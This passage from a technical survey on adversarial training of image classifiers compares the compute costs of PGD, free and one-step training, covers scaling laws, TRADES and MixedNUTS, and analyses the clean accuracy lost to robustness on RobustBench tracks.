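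The formula gives a somewhat high figure because it assumes that all passes take the same amount of compute. In a standard update, the backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the signals between layers, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. An attack step doesn't change the weights, so it can skip their gradients and halve the compute for its backward pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses this finer count. If one forward pass is one unit of compute, a standard update takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. Ten attack steps plus a standard update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as the standard update alone, and the general multiple is 1 + 2K/3. The paper's own training loop takes 27 units, or 9 times as much as a standard update, because its loss,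 TRADES, requires extra passes on the unaltered images. TRADES also penalises the network for giving different outputs for an image and its altered copy.

Several teams have timed standard and adversarial training side by side, including Shafahi and colleagues; Gupta, Dube and Verma (*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*); Johnson and Rim (*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, 2026); and Kozyra and Reinert (*TASER*, 2026).

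| Timing by | Network and images | Steps K | K + 1 | 1 + 2K/3 | Measured multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Kozyra and Reinert | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
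| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Johnson and Rim | Small network, MNIST | 40 | 41 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

Training time rises linearly with K, as both formulas predict. On CIFAR-100 (the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10), standard training took 811 minutes, two-step training 2,053 and seven-step training 5,157, so each attack step added about 621 minutes in both cases. The time rises more slowly than K + 1 implies, and ten-step training took 5 to 7 times as long as standard training in these measurements, rather than 11. Some of the gap probably comes from work such as loading images, which is done once per update regardless of the number of attack steps.

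### Larger inputs

Extra features increase the computation in every pass through the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same weights at many positions in the picture, and a 224×224 photograph has 49 times as many positions as a 32×32 one. The attack and the weight update run through the same network, so both take longer, but the ratio of their times stays about the same.

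The accounting by Bartoldson and colleagues separates the two effects. They found that a whole training run on CIFAR-10 takes about

> 7,822 · N · D

floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Applying a weight once takes two FLOPs, and an adversarial update costs 27 forward passes, so a network that applied each weight only once per pass would need 54 FLOPs per weight and image. The actual figure is 145 times that, which means that the average weight acts at about 145 positions. If the same network ran on pictures with 49 times as many pixels, the 145 would become about 7,100 and the 27 would not change.

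The available timings are roughly consistent. Shafahi and colleagues compared two-step training with a method that takes about as long as standard training. Two-step training took 2.7 times as long on CIFAR-100, which has 3,072 features, and 3.5 times as long on ImageNet, which has 150,528. They used different networks and software for the two data sets, so the increase may have nothing to do with image size. None of these teams timed one network at several input sizes.

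Developers use fewer attack steps on larger images. They usually use forty on MNIST, which has 784 features, and ten on CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025) describes ImageNet experiments that used three steps instead of ten to save computing. With these step counts, adversarial training multiplies training time by less as inputs grow, but only because developers accept a weaker inner attack.

Lists of program features can be an exception. The first layer of Grosse and colleagues' DREBIN network connects 545,333 inputs to 200 units, so it has 109 million weights. An average app has 48 features, so software that skips the zeros uses only 48 × 200 = 9,600 of those weights in a standard forward pass. A gradient attack must also calculate the effect of adding each absent feature, which involves nearly all 109 million. The multiple therefore grows with the number of features when the software skips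 zeros. If the software processes the full list every time, the multiple stays low only because standard training is also slow.

The pass-count formula fails altogether when the inner attack is not a short series of gradient steps. The general version is

> multiple = 1 + (time for one inner attack) / (time for one ordinary update)

An attacker who adds one feature per gradient computation, up to 20 features, needs at most 20 pairs of forward and backward passes, so training still takes about 21 times as much computing as ordinary training. If the attacker instead tests every candidate feature by running the network, a list of 10,000 features takes up to 10,000 forward passes for each feature added and 200,000 for all 20, as much computing as 67,000 ordinary updates. The amount of computing grows in proportion to the length of the list.

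Making a working object can take even longer. Kozyra and Reinert found that ten PGD steps added about 0.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. The fastest altered programs in Lucas and colleagues' work took 30 seconds each, about 100,000 times as long. The hardware differed, but no hardware difference is nearly that large.

### How researchers cut the cost in 2019 and 2020

In 2019 only a few groups could afford adversarial training on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues reduced the cost with what they called "free" adversarial training, which gets two gradients out of one backward pass:

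1. The training program adds the current perturbation δ to a batch of images and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. The backward pass yields the gradient for the weights and, with little extra work, the gradient for the pixels.
3. The program updates the weights with the first gradient. It moves δ by ε in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign and clips the result to the budget.
4. It repeats this m times on the same batch, then moves to the next batch and starts from the δ left over from the last one.

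When each batch is used m times in a row, the developer divides the number of passes through the data by m to keep the total number of updates constant. With m = 8, a run of 200 passes becomes 25. The network therefore trains on each image on fewer separate occasions, and a large m reduces clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, free adversarial training with m = 8 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for standard training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under a twenty-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 46.8% with free training and 45.8% with seven-step training. Shafahi and colleagues say free training is 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods; the larger figure refers to the 30-step ImageNet project.

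Free training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took under 50 hours on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs. At ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, the model kept over 40% accuracy under PGD (43.4% in the best setting), while a standard model kept almost none. At ε = 4, free training took 3,016 minutes and reached 31.9% accuracy under fifty-step PGD, compared with 10,435 minutes and 36.4% for two-step PGD training. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 narrowed the accuracy gap to under half a percentage point, but it took about 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50 and so lost most of the time saved.

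Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to a single attack step in *Fast is better than free*. Their training program first shifts each pixel value by a random amount within ±8, then takes one gradient step of size 10 and clips the total change to within ±8. Because it computes the pixel gradient and the weight gradient in separate backward passes, one epoch takes as much computation as two epochs of standard training. Without the random start, or with a step of 16, robust accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

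They reported 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 6 minutes of training, and 43% on ImageNet at ε = 2 after 12 hours. Earlier papers had reported 80 hours for PGD training on CIFAR-10, so the speed-up looks like a factor of 800. Most of it came from elsewhere. Wong and colleagues also borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls over a short run. These techniques help every method:

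| CIFAR-10 training method | Minutes as first published | Minutes with the faster techniques | Robust accuracy with the faster techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 4,966 | 68.8 | 50.7% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 20.9 | 46.2% |
| One step, random start | – | 12.2 | 46.1% |

In the third column, one-step training is 5.6 times as fast as seven-step PGD, which is a fairer measure of the time saved by using a single step. The last column shows that the seven-step network was also 4.6 points more robust, which weakens the claim that one step is as effective as PGD.

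Gupta and colleagues questioned whether training needs adversarial examples from the start. They tested a fully trained robust network on adversarial examples made against its own earlier versions. It classified those from the first epochs (passes through the training data) almost as well as unaltered images, so they had probably taught it little. Their alternative, delayed adversarial training, starts with standard training and switches to ten-step PGD once the training loss levels off, meaning that it is within a set percentage of its average over the preceding epochs.

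On CIFAR-10, networks that switched to adversarial training between epochs 55 and 85 did at least as well on both clean and attacked images as networks trained adversarially throughout. Networks that switched after the learning rate had dropped, at epoch 100, did worse, apparently because they had already converged too far to adapt. Switching after 85 of 155 epochs would cut the training time of a wide ResNet from 14.7 hours to about 7.8, based on the times that Gupta and colleagues give. They report reducing training time by a factor of up to 2.5. Developers can combine the delay with any of the faster attacks, although the delay then saves less time because the adversarial epochs are already shorter.

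### Current practice and recent timings

None of these shortcuts has replaced multi-step PGD where robust accuracy is the main goal. Training on CIFAR-10 still usually uses ten PGD steps, with TRADES or a similar loss. Free training is still a convenient option, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it for all its adversarially trained models.

Most current work on one-step training aims to make it reliable. Many of the fixes published since 2020 require additional passes or careful tuning for each data set, which reduces the time saved. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both. Its program compares the pixel gradient before the attack step with the pixel gradient after it. The second gradient takes almost no extra computation because the weight update already involves a backward pass through the attacked images. If the two gradients disagree, the loss is bending sharply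 and the program takes shorter steps. *SORA* uses the same settings for all its data sets and networks.

Improving parts of training other than the attack can also save time. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a variant that cut FLOPs and training time by 63% relative to a strong TRADES baseline. Its robust accuracy was similar, and its clean accuracy was 1.6 to 1.9 points higher.

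Johnson and Rim's method, from August 2026, looks for directions in which the network's output is likely to be sensitive, without using pixel gradients. It relies on a common type of network being linear except where its units set negative signals to zero. At each layer, the program records what this zeroing changed and sends the difference through the remaining layers as if they were linear. The results are these directions, and the training loss penalises the network if a shift along one of them would change its answer.

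An epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds with this method, compared with about 5.4 for standard training and 110.5 for 40-step PGD. The method was therefore 8.7 times as fast as 40-step PGD and took about as long as training with 2.8 PGD steps. Its robustness matched three-step PGD only for changes of up to 2% of an image's length. Changes that small did little harm even to the standard model, which still had 98.6% accuracy at 2%, compared with about 99.0% for the protected models. At 15%, the new method kept 60.3% accuracy and 40-step PGD kept 76.0%. The method also needs a longer forward computation for deeper networks, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that it works on larger images.

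Kozyra and Reinert's TASER method increases training time by adding a penalty for strong network responses to changes that make an image less typical of the training data. On an A10 GPU, it multiplied the time for standard training by 2.45 and the time for five kinds of adversarial training by 1.17 to 1.27. It added about 0.08 to 0.11 milliseconds per image in all cases, which is a smaller proportional increase for adversarial training because each update already takes longer.

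The value of the extra time depends on the rest of the training setup. With TRADES and no data augmentation, the penalty raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.0% to 29.4%. Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, a routine augmentation that takes little compute, raised it to 34.4% without the penalty. Adding the penalty to this augmented version reduced it to 25.7%.

### How much robustness more computing buys

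Researchers can also use more computing to train each model instead of less. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% about six years later. They also estimated how performance improves with computing and found that extra FLOPs help adversarial training less than they help standard training.

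Bartoldson and colleagues measured the relationship in more detail, with over 200 training runs. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

> loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The constants A, B, α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the network and the data grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the researchers added synthetic ones from image generators and let B and E depend on the quality of those images. With good synthetic data, a hundredfold increase in computing is best used to make the network and the data set each about ten times as large.

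Guided by the law, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.6% under AutoAttack. The previous record-holder used the same amount of computing but had 267 million weights and reached 70.7%. The largest run used over 10²¹ FLOPs and reached 73.7%, with 93.7% clean accuracy. That is a few per cent of the computing estimated for the language model Llama 7B, although the classifier's images are only 32 pixels wide. The total covers only the training loop and excludes the computing used to generate the 300 million synthetic images.

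Further gains look likely to require far more compute. The fitted law levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 GPUs. At the same speed, 10²¹ FLOPs would occupy one GPU for about 27 days. A further 16 points would thus take a billion times as much compute. This estimate assumes present training methods and extrapolates over nine powers of ten, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. Even if it were a million times too high, the target would still be out of reach for a benchmark of this kind.

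The predicted ceiling may reflect the test more than the networks. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming that people would correctly label all the others, average human accuracy was 90.5%, close to the ceiling. The three judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The judges were few and not impartial, and the scaling law covers only CIFAR-10, so these figures don't carry over to ImageNet or to software.

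### The cost of testing

Testing a network's robustness can take longer than training the network to be robust. Wong and colleagues tested their networks with fifty-step PGD from ten random starting points, which takes 500 pairs of forward and backward passes per image. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is up to 5 million pairs, the same number as 50 epochs of their one-step training.

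The strongest tests take a lot of computing, so researchers use them sparingly. Bartoldson and colleagues used forty-step PGD to fit their scaling laws and kept AutoAttack for the final models. The PGD test takes much less computing but tends to overstate robust accuracy by about one percentage point. Kozyra and Reinert ran AutoAttack on the full test set in most cases. They used only 1,000 images for SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by running the network thousands of times per image. With a sample of that size, a robust accuracy near 40% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

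A test that uses more computation is not necessarily better. Johnson and Rim attacked their standard MNIST model with 20 runs of PGD, of 1,000 steps each, and made it misclassify 9.8% of the images. AutoAttack, with the same budget and its fixed settings, made it misclassify 28.0%.

### Timings from different hardware

A published training time depends on the GPU, network, numerical precision and number of epochs as well as the inner attack. The two times reported for seven-step PGD, 4,966 and 68.8 minutes, differ by a factor of 72. The 4,966-minute figure is itself uncertain, because Shafahi and colleagues list 5,418 minutes for what appears to be the same network, with nearly identical accuracy. Comparing times from separate papers therefore cannot show which method is faster. It also cannot show how training time depends on the number of features, because studies of larger images also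 use different networks and more GPUs.

Ratios measured on one machine are more informative, but they usually cover a single run with settings already chosen. Gupta and colleagues point out that free training may need several runs to find a suitable m, since a bad choice sharply reduces clean accuracy. Johnson and Rim picked their model from 25 random initialisations, and seconds per epoch do not include that extra computation.

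FLOP counts remove the effect of hardware, but two methods with equal FLOPs can still take different amounts of time, depending on how well each keeps the GPU busy. Each PGD step needs the result of the previous one, so extra GPUs can process more images at once but cannot run the K steps for one image in parallel.

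## Clean accuracy lost on image benchmarks

VanillaBench, Bunzel's July 2026 audit, measures the clean-accuracy gap for 186 networks listed on RobustBench, across four tracks. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and CIFAR-100 tracks, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and on the ImageNet track by up to 4. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track, the change to the whole image can have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. All the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

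The gap depends heavily on the choice of standard model, so Bunzel used several. For each data set, these included the best and the median standard model from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. For each robust network, Bunzel also looked up a standard model with the same or a similar architecture (the type, number and size of a network's layers).

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Gap to matching architecture |
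|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

The best standard models reach a clean accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. They are the right comparison for a developer who can choose any available model, but many have better architectures than the robust networks, so adversarial training explains only part of the gap. Comparing models with the same architecture reduces the gap by over a third on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and by about half on ImageNet.

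The ten most robust networks on each track lose less clean accuracy than the average network. They trail the best standard model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 5.70 on CIFAR-10 ℓ2, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. Clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together across published networks because a better architecture or more data improves both. Robustness can still reduce clean accuracy when the architecture and data are fixed. On ImageNet, the robust networks' mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

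### Checking the audit

Bunzel found a standard accuracy for exactly the same architecture in 90 cases and used that of a related architecture in another 94. With exact matches alone, the mean gap is −7.92 on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, −4.04 on CIFAR-10 ℓ2, −13.96 on CIFAR-100 and −8.52 on ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-100 gap is smaller than it is with all matches included.

That exception probably comes from a mistake. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network common on the leaderboards, and used the figure for the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. One WideResNet-70-16 has 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a reported gap of −20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. But that is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The largest gap on the CIFAR-100 track, −34.48 points, implies the same baseline. RobustBench lists nine CIFAR-100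 entries built on WideResNet-70-16. If all nine have the wrong baseline, replacing it with 80.75%, the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10, changes the track's mean gap from −17.47 to about −14.0 points, nearly the same as the figure for exact matches.

Other errors matter less. One caption in the audit gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 network, although the average in the tables is 87.49%. Bunzel calls the gap universally negative, but two networks beat their matched standard model by about 0.4 points. The averages also include networks that are poor examples of adversarial training. The largest CIFAR-10 gap, −54.77 points to the best standard model, is for a five-layer network designed for provable robustness, and four other networks on that track have robust accuracy below 2%. Leaving out all five would raise mean robust accuracy from 53.4% to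 about 55.9% and barely change mean clean accuracy.

A more serious limitation is that Bunzel compared published figures and did not train any pairs of networks. The audit uses 96.0% as the standard accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench reaches 94.78%, and this choice changes the gap by 1.2 points. Many robust networks were also trained on millions of generated images that were not used to train the standard ones, so the comparison understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Still, when Mądry and colleagues trained a pair, they found a gap of −7.9 points on CIFAR-10, close to the audit's average.

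The catalogue stops at 2024, but the newest leaderboard entries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were still from that year in April 2026. Bunzel names MeanSparse, an add-on that filters a trained network's internal signals, as the most robust method on every track. On CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, it has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filter reduces this to 73.10%. The network that MeanSparse modifies, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% robust accuracy without the filter and so ranks first.

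### Budget, classes and number of features

These tracks are weak evidence about the effect of high dimension. ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many features as CIFAR-10 inputs, and the matched gaps are similar, at −8.5 and −7.6 points. But the ImageNet attacker has half the budget per pixel, and its networks have different architectures and far more training images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of features and the same budget as CIFAR-10, but its gap is nearly twice as large even after the correction. It has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Task difficulty can therefore change the gap substantially even when the number of features stays the same.

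The perturbation budget, ε, also strongly affects clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack. As ε rose from 2 to 4 to 16, clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.7% to 58.4%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 76.1% to 62.1% to 25.9%. At ε = 16, plain FGSM training gave a higher clean accuracy, 74.6%, but no robustness, so a small loss of clean accuracy can mean that adversarial training failed.

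The small gap in clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track probably has more to do with the smaller perturbation budget than with the norm. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change whose ℓ2 length is more than three times the ℓ2 track's limit of 0.5.

### TRADES and its weight β

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. The best-known method for this is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). A network's robust error is the share of inputs it gets wrong under attack. TRADES splits this into the natural error, the share the network already gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error, the share it gets right but would get wrong after a permitted change. The TRADES network on RobustBench has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, so its natural error is 15.08% and its boundary error is 31.84%.

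The TRADES loss has one term for each:

> loss = CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to image x. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the original. The inner attack looks for the δ that maximizes this difference. With β = 0, the method reduces to standard training, and a larger β puts more weight on stability.

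Suppose network A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 after the attack, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. A has a cross-entropy of 0.105 and a KL divergence of 0.226, and B has 0.357 and 0.022. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus β times the KL divergence. At β = 1 it is 0.33 for A and 0.38 for B, so training favours A, which is more confident on the original image. At β = 6, a common setting, it is 1.46 for A and 0.49 for B, so training favours B, whose prediction changes less under attack.

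In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks with PGD and with TRADES at β = 6 under otherwise similar conditions. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 had 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy with PGD, and 85.35% and 51.88% with TRADES. TRADES therefore lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. On the leaderboard, the TRADES network is 9 points more robust than a network of the same architecture by Mądry and colleagues, but most of that lead probably came from other improvements in training.

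Changing the loss function can improve both clean and robust accuracy. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes a loss that beat TRADES by 2.54 percentage points in clean accuracy and 1.12 in robust accuracy with a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100.

### Extra and generated data

More training data has helped much more than new loss functions. The table shows the WideResNet-70-16 entries on RobustBench, with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for each.

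| Training data | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own images | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| Plus 1 million generated images | 88.54% | 64.20% | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| Plus additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| Plus 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The fairest comparison is between the entries trained on only the benchmark's own images and those trained with additional real images, because both come from the same 2020 paper. On CIFAR-10, adding real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. The 50 million generated images come from a later project that used a better image generator, and its other training settings may also have helped.

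In the artificial problem by Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. On real images, part of the gap evidently does come from a shortage of data. A theorem that Wang, Ye and colleagues quote suggests why, and it involves the number of features, d. It concerns two normally distributed classes that are so far apart that a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error. Under an ℓ∞ attack, however, every learning method does little better than guessing if the number of labelled examples is below a constant times

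> ε²√d / log d

With ε fixed, the minimum number of labelled training examples needed is 4.7 times as high for 150,528 features as for 3,072. Unlabelled examples can make up for a shortage of labelled ones, and a number proportional to ε²√d is enough, where d is the number of features.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version of TRADES that uses unlabelled data. The developer first trains a standard model, which is more accurate than the robust network, and uses it to label this data. The developer then trains the robust network to match those labels, using a loss that also penalises it if its predictions under attack differ from the standard model's.

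*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test of extra data, which applied a method called AdvXL to more than a billion captioned images from the web. AdvXL reduced the computing needed by training mostly on small images with a weak attack. For the largest networks, the long first stage used images of 84 pixels per side, which have about a seventh as many features as the usual 224-pixel images. Short final stages used larger images and three PGD steps. In a smaller test on ImageNet alone, training first at 112 pixels instead of 224 reduced the computing by about 75%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points. Without the final stage, robust accuracy in this test was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

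The largest AdvXL network, with a billion weights, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack on ImageNet. Bunzel's catalogue does not include it, and the most robust ImageNet network listed there scores 78.80% and 62.12% on the same measures. AdvXL's clean accuracy is 7.1 points below that of the best standard model in the audit. Its training took about 12 times as much computing as that of the most robust earlier network in the AdvXL paper's comparison. Without a standard network trained on the same web images, it is impossible to tell how much accuracy was lost to the adversarial part of the training.

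### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Another option is to keep two networks and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities from a standard and a robust network:

> mixed probability = (1 − α) · standard + α · robust

The weight α is at least 1/2, because otherwise an attacker who fools the standard network could always override the robust one. The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard networks are often extremely confident in wrong answers under attack, so MixedNUTS discards their confidence and gives their top class a probability of 1. The robust network's answer then prevails if the robust network gives it a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than that of every other class.

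Suppose α = 0.6, which makes this margin 0.67. On an unaltered picture of a truck, the robust network gives "car" 0.45 and "truck" 0.40, while the standard network outputs "truck". The mixture gives "truck" 0.64 and "car" 0.27, so adding the standard network corrects the robust network's mistake. On an attacked picture, the standard network outputs "cat", but the robust network gives "truck" 0.90 and "cat" 0.05. The mixture gives "truck" 0.54 and "cat" 0.43, which matches the robust network's answer.

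Bai and colleagues use a formula to widen the difference between the robust network's high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The formula pushes low scores towards zero and then raises the scores to a power. It has three adjustable numbers, and neither network needs further training. To set these numbers and α, the developer attacks about 1,000 images, which took 1 to 3 hours on one GPU, and then tries 512 combinations in a few seconds.

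On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS reached 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy. Compared with the best robust network that does not use mixing, its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher and its robust accuracy 0.87 points lower. On ImageNet, it reached 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy. The large gain in clean accuracy comes from the separate standard network, and every image has to pass through both that network and the robust one. Adversarial training itself still lowers clean accuracy as much as before.

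### A recent attempt to reduce the loss

*Robust Alignment* describes RAAT, a method that changes how a single network is trained. Wang, Ye and colleagues first looked at borderline training images, those for which an attack can change the network's prediction with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed the network's final robustness, while weakening it on the other images seriously reduced robustness. RAAT therefore uses a tenth of the budget for borderline images and the full budget for the rest.

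RAAT also adds a term to the loss. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, attacks each one, and blends the two attacked versions. The added term penalises the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked versions. This is meant to let the network's internal signals change smoothly with the image, as long as the final label stays the same.

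RAAT improves only slightly on PGD training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.80 points, but clean accuracy rose only from 87.49% to 87.54%, well within the variation between runs. A standard network of that type reaches about 95% clean accuracy, so RAAT closes almost none of the gap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on for existing networks and reports a modest loss of clean accuracy, which it calls a common trade-off.

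### When robust training raises overall accuracy

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. A standard model has clean accuracy a₀ and robust accuracy r₀, and an adversarially trained model has a₁ and r₁. The standard model's overall accuracy is (1 − q)a₀ + q·r₀, and the other model's is (1 − q)a₁ + q·r₁. Robust training therefore raises overall accuracy if

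> q(r₁ − r₀) > (1 − q)(a₀ − a₁)

The left side is the gain on attacked inputs, and the right side is the loss on ordinary ones. On RobustBench, the standard CIFAR-10 network has 0.0% robust accuracy, so r₀ is close to zero for an attack this strong. With the audit's averages for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, the break-even share of attacked inputs is 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%, and for ImageNet it is about 15%. These shares are high for most image classifiers, which rarely face attackers.

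This calculation treats all errors as equally costly. If an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an error on an ordinary one, the condition becomes

> q · k · (r₁ − r₀) > (1 − q)(a₀ − a₁)

| Track | Break-even q, equal costs | Attacked errors 10 times as costly | Attacked errors 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | 4.4% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
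| CIFAR-100 ℓ∞, corrected gap | 30% | 4.2% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet ℓ∞ | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

If one CIFAR-10 input in a thousand is an attack, robust training is worthwhile only when misclassifying an attack does at least 142 times as much harm as misclassifying an ordinary input. That ratio could be realistic for a system that controls access to a building, but probably not for one that sorts holiday photographs. If misclassifying an ordinary input is instead ten times as harmful as misclassifying an attack, robust training is worthwhile only when at least 59% of inputs are attacks.

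The best networks do much better than the averages, which include many old networks. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.7% clean accuracy, and it has the same overall accuracy as a standard network with 96% clean accuracy when about 3% of inputs are attacks.

The same rule can compare two defences. In the WideResNet-28-10 experiment, TRADES has higher overall accuracy than PGD training only if more than 70% of inputs are attacked. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has higher overall accuracy than the best unmixed network unless more than 90% of inputs are attacked. For most uses, a developer who already has a robust network would gain more from recovering clean accuracy than from another point of robustness.

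Real attacks may be weaker than AutoAttack, which has full access to the network. If a standard model had 30% accuracy under a weaker attack and a robust one had 60%, the CIFAR-10 break-even share would rise from 12% to 20%. The defence can also change the share q, since attackers may give up on a robust classifier or retry until an attempt succeeds. For malware detectors, the rule needs separate terms for false alarms and missed malware, because attackers alter only the malicious files.

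## Linear models with more features than samples

Linear models are common in genetics, where a study may have far more markers than individuals and a more flexible model would easily overfit. In adversarial training of linear models, a formula replaces the inner attack.

Suppose a model predicts a number y, such as a plant's height, as w·x. Its error on one example is the residual r = y − w·x. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst attack moves the prediction ε‖w‖₁ further from y, so the squared loss under attack is exactly

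> (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)²

With a residual of 0.5, ‖w‖₁ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the attack raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64. For an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁. The resulting training problem is convex, so it has no local minima worse than the global one, and an accurate solver finds the best weights. Nobody can guarantee this for a neural network.

### The attack as a penalty on large weights

Multiplying out the square and averaging over the training examples gives

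> mean of r² + 2ε · (mean of |r|) · ‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the other two penalise large weights. Lasso, a common method in genetics, minimises the mean of r² plus λ‖w‖₁, where the user chooses the penalty strength λ. It sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of relevant markers. Ridge regression penalises ‖w‖₂² instead, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any zero.

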